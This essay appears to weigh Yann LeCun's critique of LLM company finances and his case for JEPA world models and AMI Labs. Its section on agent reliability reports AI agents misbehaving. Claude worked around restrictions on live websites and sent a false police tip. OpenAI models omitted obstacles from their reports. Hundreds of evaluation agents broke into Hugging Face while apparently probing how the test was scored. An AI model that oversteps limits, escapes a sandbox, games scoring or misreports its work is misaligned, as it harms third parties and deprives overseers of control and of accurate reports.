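Part of this fits LeCun's account well. Investors learned that OpenAI's customers were spending less than planned and sold shares in companies that depend on OpenAI's spending. But Huang's resignation and the missing accounts have nothing to do with whether AI services cover their costs, and Nvidia's shares began to fall weeks before the news about OpenAI's revenue. OpenAI's smaller funding round is more relevant than Nvidia's share price because it concerns the investors LeCun was talking about. They are still offering money, though less than OpenAI first wanted.

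### What would count against LeCun

LeCun gave no date, so it is too early to say that he was wrong. The alternatives he set out also include good outcomes. If the labs cut their costs, become profitable and keep their valuations, he can say that they did what he told them to.

LeCun said that the present situation can't go on for very long, and two years is a generous reading of that. He will have been wrong if, in June 2028, OpenAI is still losing money on this scale, its prices and costs per user are much the same, and investors are still covering the losses without a crash.

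His reasoning would also look weak if OpenAI became profitable through growth or advertising, without raising its prices or making its answers cheaper to produce. Anthropic's recovery comes close to this, but some of it probably came from cheaper computing, which LeCun would count as cutting costs. Anthropic hasn't published what it spends to produce a token.

Even a crash wouldn't necessarily prove LeCun right. If the labs were making money by then and shares fell because companies had built too many data centres, the cause would not be the one he described, that users pay less than it costs to serve them.

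## World models and LeCun's own stake

LeCun's doubts are technical as well as financial. eWeek quotes him as telling CNBC that he didn't expect "generalized reliable agentic systems until they're based on world models". If he is right, OpenAI and Anthropic may build useful, even impressive agents without world models, but never ones that a customer can trust with every job.

As of December 2026, LeCun is right that nobody has such agents. His evidence that world models are the solution is much weaker, because researchers have so far mostly used them to push blocks and pick up objects in laboratories. His company, AMI Labs, hopes to sell this solution and had raised about $1 billion on the idea three months before the interview. His financial stake is a good reason to check his claims, but it isn't evidence that they are wrong.

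### The case against LLMs

At the RAISE Summit in Paris in July, LeCun argued that a child learns more about the world by watching it than the biggest chatbot learns from all the text online (Dina, 2026, *A toddler beats ChatGPT*). Much of what a four-year-old knows doesn't appear in any text, and some of it is hard to put into words. A robot can't learn from a book exactly how hard to grip an egg, for example. The argument is strong for robots but weaker for agents that work on computers, because programs, documents and web pages are mostly text.

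He also thinks predicting the next word suits some subjects much better than others. In Seoul in October, he said it works very well for predictable sequences such as code and mathematics, but that most information in the real world is far less predictable than language, according to Nam's *AI pioneer sees Korea's role in developing world model* (2026). In iNews24's account of the visit, *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* (2026), he says that outside mathematics and software, today's AI replays knowledge people have already accumulated.

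Code and mathematics are two very large exceptions, and "predictable" doesn't describe them well. If the proof of the Riemann hypothesis had been predictable, somebody would probably have found it in the 167 years before Claude helped find it. In both fields, a computer can often check an answer easily, by running tests on a program or putting a proof through a proof checker. Developers can therefore let a model try a problem thousands of times and train it on the attempts that worked. If easy checking is what matters, LLMs should also get good at other work with a clear right answer, including some physical work that developers can simulate accurately.

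LeCun's most important premise, which he stated in Seoul, is that any agent needs "the ability to predict the consequences of its own actions", because otherwise nobody can be sure that it will act safely or finish the task. He is clearly right about irreversible actions, such as sending an email or cutting a piece of steel. But an agent can often do without much foresight when its mistakes are easy to undo. For example, a coding agent that breaks a program can restore the old version.

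Whether LLMs lack this ability depends on what counts as a world model. When a programmer asks an LLM what will happen if she deletes a folder, it predicts the result of an action, and its answer is usually right. LeCun has complained that the term "world model" is "quickly becoming a buzzword" (O'Brien, 2026, *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'*). Fei-Fei Li, whose start-up World Labs also builds world models, calls it one of the most overloaded terms in AI.

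Under a loose enough definition of "world model", LeCun's claim would be almost impossible to refute. If an LLM agent became reliable, he could say that it must have formed a world model during training. It is fairer to hold him to the narrower claim that developers must deliberately build a system that predicts consequences and train it mostly on data other than text, as AMI Labs is trying to do.

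### How JEPA works

LeCun set out his alternative in 2022, while still at Meta, in the position paper *A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence*. He proposed a design called the joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA. An embedding is a compact list of numbers that describes something, such as a photograph. A JEPA predicts the embedding of a camera's next image rather than the image itself.

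An AI model that generates video has to fill in every pixel. LeCun objects that this uses up the model's capacity on details that don't matter for planning, according to *GURU* (2026), a paper on AI for engineering. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) gives blades of grass as an example. A robot trying to catch a ball rolling across a lawn needs to know where the ball is going, but it can ignore how each blade of grass will move, which it couldn't predict anyway.

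A JEPA for planning has two main parts. The encoder, E, turns an observation such as a camera image into a description. The predictor, P, takes that description and an action, and forecasts the description of the next observation. During training, the computer compares the forecast with the encoder's description of what actually came next, then adjusts both parts to reduce the gap. *Flow Policies as Actions of Skill-Level World Models* (2026), a paper on robot planning, gives the quantity that training minimises. In slightly simpler notation, it is:

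$$L = \| P(E(o_t), a_t) - E(o_{t+1}) \|^2 + \lambda R(E)$$

$o_t$ is the observation at time t, $a_t$ is the action, and $o_{t+1}$ is the next observation. The first term is the squared gap between the forecast and the actual description, averaged over all recorded examples. R(E) is a penalty on bad encoders, and λ sets its weight.

Suppose a description has only two numbers, which happen to give a cup's position on a table. The cup is at (3, 5) and a robot pushes it two units to the right. The predictor forecasts (5, 5), but the cup slides a little and ends up at (5, 6). The squared gap is 0² + 1² = 1, and training makes small changes to both the encoder and the predictor to make the gap smaller next time. Real descriptions have many more numbers, and nobody specifies what any of them should mean.

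Without the penalty, the first term has an easy but useless solution. If the encoder describes every image as (0, 0), the predictor can always forecast (0, 0) and the gap is always zero, but the descriptions no longer distinguish a cup on the table from a cup on the floor. Researchers call this collapse, and preventing it is one of the main difficulties in training a JEPA.

Assran and colleagues took V-JEPA 2's target descriptions from a second encoder, whose internal numbers are a slowly changing average of the first one's. Training never adjusts the second encoder directly, which makes it harder for the two to settle on a constant output. Researchers don't fully understand why this works. *LeWorldModel* (Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues, 2026), which LeCun co-wrote, uses the penalty instead. The penalty is low when the descriptions spread out in a round, bell-shaped cloud and high when they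 bunch together. Checking the shape of a cloud with many dimensions is hard, so the computer checks it along 1,024 random directions, one at a time. The method leaves λ as the only setting in the formula that researchers really have to tune, compared with six in the closest earlier method.

To plan, LeWorldModel starts with an image of the present situation and an image of the goal, and its encoder turns each into a description. The computer generates many random sequences of actions, and the predictor predicts step by step where each would lead. The computer then measures how far each predicted outcome is from the goal's description, keeps the closest sequences, and generates new ones that resemble them. After several rounds, the agent carries out the first few actions of the best sequence, takes a new image, and plans again.

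Planning again is necessary because each forecast starts from the one before it, so a small mistake at the first step makes the tenth step worse. Maes and colleagues note that these accumulated errors can spoil a long plan. LLM agents have a similar problem and handle it in a similar way. For example, a coding agent that runs its program after every change is also correcting its expectations.

### What JEPA has achieved so far

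The table gives results from the two papers. V-JEPA 2-AC is a version of V-JEPA 2 that can take actions into account.

| Model | Training data | Parameters | Results |
|---|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 (2025) | More than 1 million hours of internet video | About 1 billion | Recognised the motion in 77.3% of test clips; scored 39.7% at anticipating a person's next action in a kitchen, with five guesses allowed |
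| V-JEPA 2-AC (2025) | Under 62 hours of robot video, on top of V-JEPA 2's training | 300 million in the new predictor | Picked up and placed objects with robot arms in two labs |
| LeWorldModel (2026) | Recordings of simulated tasks | 15 million | 18% higher success rate than the closest earlier method at pushing a block into position; planned up to 48 times faster than a system with a large ready-made encoder |

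The robot result is the best evidence for LeCun's approach. Assran and colleagues collected no data from the robots in those two labs and didn't train the model for the particular tasks. Robot data is slow and expensive to collect, so needing only 62 hours of it is an advantage. But people gave the robot pictures of the goal and, for longer tasks, of intermediate goals, which made the planning easier.

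V-JEPA 2-AC also needed about 16 seconds to plan each action, according to the survey *From Generation to Simulation* (2026). Planning by generating video took about four minutes under similar conditions, which supports LeCun's argument against predicting pixels. But 16 seconds is still far too slow for many uses, since a car at 50 kilometres an hour travels more than 200 metres in that time.

V-JEPA 2 complicates LeCun's comparison with a child. A four-year-old has been awake for roughly 16,000 hours. V-JEPA 2 learned from at least 60 times as many hours of video, yet it still can't do what the child can. The child does get sharper images, along with touch, sound and years of practice at moving things. Even so, the result suggests that a shortage of visual data isn't the main thing holding AI back. Either the learning method is still much worse than a child's, or watching video can't replace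 physically interacting with the world.

LeWorldModel is more modest but easier to build on, because a researcher can train it on a single graphics chip in a few hours. It evidently learned some physics without being taught any, since Maes and colleagues could read physical quantities out of its descriptions and it reliably detected physically implausible events.

By the autumn, researchers were using JEPA for other purposes too. *AD-E2E-JEPA* (2026) applies it to driving, the task LeCun most often uses to show what AI lacks. *H-JEPA* (2026) covers hierarchical world models, which plan large steps first and then fill in the small ones. This could help keep errors from accumulating, since a plan of ten large steps has fewer places to go wrong than one of 1,000 small ones.

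People who work on JEPA are more cautious about it than LeCun's interviews suggest. In January, *Value-guided action planning with JEPA world models* (2026) described earlier planning results as "promising yet still limited". Tech Times' *Yann LeCun World Models Bet* (2026) found that new papers from LeCun's circle in late May supported JEPA's aim but showed that current models were brittle. None of these results comes from the kind of work OpenAI and Anthropic sell, such as writing software or handling invoices.

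LeCun's approach may also complement LLMs rather than replace them. Assran and colleagues connected V-JEPA 2 to an LLM and got the best results for a model of that size on several video question-answering tests. If the two work well together, OpenAI could add a world model to its agents and keep nearly everything it has built.

### How reliable LLM agents are

By December 2026, LLM agents often finished software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Customer testimonials for Anthropic's release of Claude Fable 5.1 mentioned unattended runs of 38 hours (Parekh, 2026, *'New and Improved' in AI Models, Anthropic, OpenAI & Google. ARD #154*). Companies choose their testimonials, so this shows what agents can do but not what they typically do. Together with the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, though, it rules out the view that LLMs can't do difficult work over many steps. LeCun's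 concession on code and mathematics suggests that he no longer holds that view, if he ever did.

Reliability is harder, because an agent that usually succeeds can still fail too often to work alone. An agent that gets each step right 99% of the time will finish a 100-step task without a mistake only 37% of the time. If it also notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes, it will succeed about 90% of the time. That improvement doesn't require a new kind of AI, but a company that runs 1,000 such tasks a day would still have almost 100 failures to find.

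The labs' own reports show that agents still do things their developers don't want. On 9 October, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, about actions that Claude had taken on real websites, including US government sites. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction when it should have stopped. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported in October that in one case, in July, Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders.

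In *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its new models took fewer improper actions than GPT-6 Astra in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, though, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A customer who isn't told about the missing file may rely on a result she should discard.

It is not obvious that a world model would have prevented any of this. The police tip is LeCun's best example, since an agent that considered the consequences should have expected a real detective to read it. The agents' failure to mention obstacles fits his argument badly, because an agent that leaves a missing file out of its report misrepresents the past, which has little to do with predicting the future. OpenAI also says that extra instructions in Codex, its coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions, so at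 least part of the problem has a much simpler solution than a new architecture.

The most serious incident of the year fits worst. In July, during a cybersecurity evaluation, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. METR, an independent evaluator, found that about 700 agents joined the attack and that they mainly seemed to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. Agents that can carry out a break-in must be fairly good at predicting what their actions will do, so the problem was their goal.

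LeCun's own explanation of the recent incidents doesn't help his case for world models. He told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and that the labs had put them in "leaky and horribly designed" sandboxes, the closed environments in which developers test software. If so, these were failures of computer security, and agents with world models could have escaped through the same holes. He is probably right about the sandboxes, but OpenAI hadn't asked its agents to attack another company, so they weren't doing exactly what they had been asked to do.

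A planner with an excellent world model can still pursue its goal in an unsafe way. LeWorldModel's planner scores a sequence of actions only by how close it ends up to the goal, so a robot arm that swings past somebody's face to reach a cup would score as well as one that takes a safer route. LeCun's 2022 design allows extra penalties that could rule out such behaviour, but the designers would have to anticipate the dangers. People who write instructions for LLM agents have the same difficulty.

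LeCun is therefore right about the state of agents, but he hasn't shown that he knows the cause. He will be proved wrong if LLM agents without a separately trained world model become so dependable at ordinary office work that companies stop checking most of it. LLM agents improved so much in 2026 that this seems more likely than a company such as AMI Labs reaching that level first. The evidence on robots is more favourable to LeCun, because the shortage of useful text is a real obstacle there.

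### AMI Labs' money and plans

AMI (Advanced Machine Intelligence) announced on 10 March 2026 that it had raised $1.03 billion at a valuation of $3.5 billion before the new money, according to Reuters' *Ex-Meta AI chief Yann LeCun's AMI raises $1.03 billion* (2026). The investment brings the company's value to about $4.5 billion, and the new investors own roughly 23% of it. SiliconANGLE's *Yann LeCun's new startup AMI Labs raises $1.03B to train world models* (2026) gives $3.5 billion as the value after the deal, but that figure excludes the new money.

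LeCun had already raised this money when he attacked the LLM companies in the June interview, though some accounts give the impression that he was still trying to raise it. He may well have been thinking about the next round, as the head of any young company would, but he wasn't raising money at the time.

The round's lead investors included Cathay Innovation, Greycroft, Hiro Capital, HV Capital and Jeff Bezos' investment office, Bezos Expeditions. Nvidia and Samsung also took part, according to Bloomberg's *Yann LeCun's New AI Startup Raises $1 Billion in Seed Funding* (2026). Their investment is weak evidence that they share LeCun's view of LLMs. Nvidia profits from selling the chips that LLMs run on, and its small stake is a hedge in case LeCun is right.

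Meta didn't invest in AMI. LeCun says he told Zuckerberg that he could do the work "faster, cheaper, and better outside of Meta", and that Zuckerberg agreed they could work together. Abdullahi reports in *Yann LeCun, Meta's Former AI Chief, Launches $1B Startup* that the two companies were discussing a partnership and that LeCun imagines AMI's models running assistants on Meta's smart glasses. Yet he left Meta partly because of its focus on short-term products.

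AMI has not announced a product. In September its vice-president for world models, Michael Rabbat, who also worked on V-JEPA 2, said the company was in a "research and building phase". ClawBeat's *World model companies are keeping a lot of secrets* (2026), which summarises a TechCrunch report, says AMI has explored, through partnerships, manufacturing, biomedicine and software for doctors. *'I think he's completely deluded'* (Constantin, 2026) describes AMI's work as world models for industry. In Seoul, LeCun said Korea could contribute its manufacturing strength and AI researchers.

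World-model companies tell even their suppliers very little. Begeek's *World models* (2026) describes this secrecy as a strategy, because a company that names its market early invites competitors to copy it or get there first. That may be true, but companies also keep quiet when they haven't decided what to sell. AMI may not have decided yet, because factories, medicine and smart glasses have so little in common.

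It has strong competitors. World Labs also raised $1 billion and is already demonstrating Marble, which creates scenes for games, film effects and robotics. Google DeepMind has released Gemini Robotics, a family of models for robots, and has partnerships with robot makers. Google can fund this work from its profits for as long as it likes.

The research firm Sacra says AMI isn't aiming for near-term revenue, so the company depends on its $1.03 billion lasting until its research turns into something businesses will buy. AMI doesn't seem to have raised any more since March. OpenAI would use up the same amount in about nine days at the rate of its adjusted third-quarter losses.

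LeCun complains that investors are paying for the LLM companies, but investors also pay for everything AMI does. Before AMI launched, Fortune (2025) observed that such a high valuation for a start-up without revenue had added to fears of an AI bubble. However, LeCun accuses the labs of selling a service for less than it costs to provide, while AMI spends investors' money on research that may pay off later. Spending on research in this way is normal for a start-up, and it is also the best defence of OpenAI's spending on training.

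### What LeCun stands to gain

If investors and researchers lose faith in LLMs, some of the money that now goes to OpenAI and Anthropic might go to AMI Labs, which would also find it easier to hire good researchers.

But LeCun believed in world models long before he started AMI. He published the JEPA proposal in 2022 while working at Meta, and he kept arguing for it while Meta spent billions of dollars on LLMs. At the time, he had an interest in favoring LLMs, or at least a reason to keep quiet. He seems to have started AMI because he believed in world models, rather than adopted the belief to sell something.

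LeCun benefits if investors move from LLMs to world models, but he would probably lose from the collapse he warned about. AMI will need more money before it earns much, and after a crash in AI shares, investors might well refuse to fund any AI company without revenue. In August he also joined 224 Ventures, an investment fund with more than $100 million in assets. The fund invests $1 million to $5 million at a time in young AI companies, according to *Yann LeCun's second attempt at a VC fund lands with $100M* (Stanciuc, 2026). Those companies would also struggle to raise money in a crash.

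His stake is more likely to affect how confident he sounds and what he leaves out. He often mentions the teenager who learns to drive in 20 hours, but in the reported interviews he doesn't say how slowly V-JEPA 2-AC plans. "Until they're based on world models" is also a much stronger claim than the published results support. He may be that sure, as he has been for years, but someone with no company to promote would have less reason to put it so strongly.

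Readers can check most of what LeCun told CNBC against other people's figures, but his claim about world models is a forecast, and so far it depends heavily on his judgment. That judgment deserves considerable weight, since few people know more about how neural networks learn. The people who tell investors that LLM agents will soon be reliable also have a conflict of interest, and theirs is much larger because companies worth hundreds of billions of dollars depend on that prediction.
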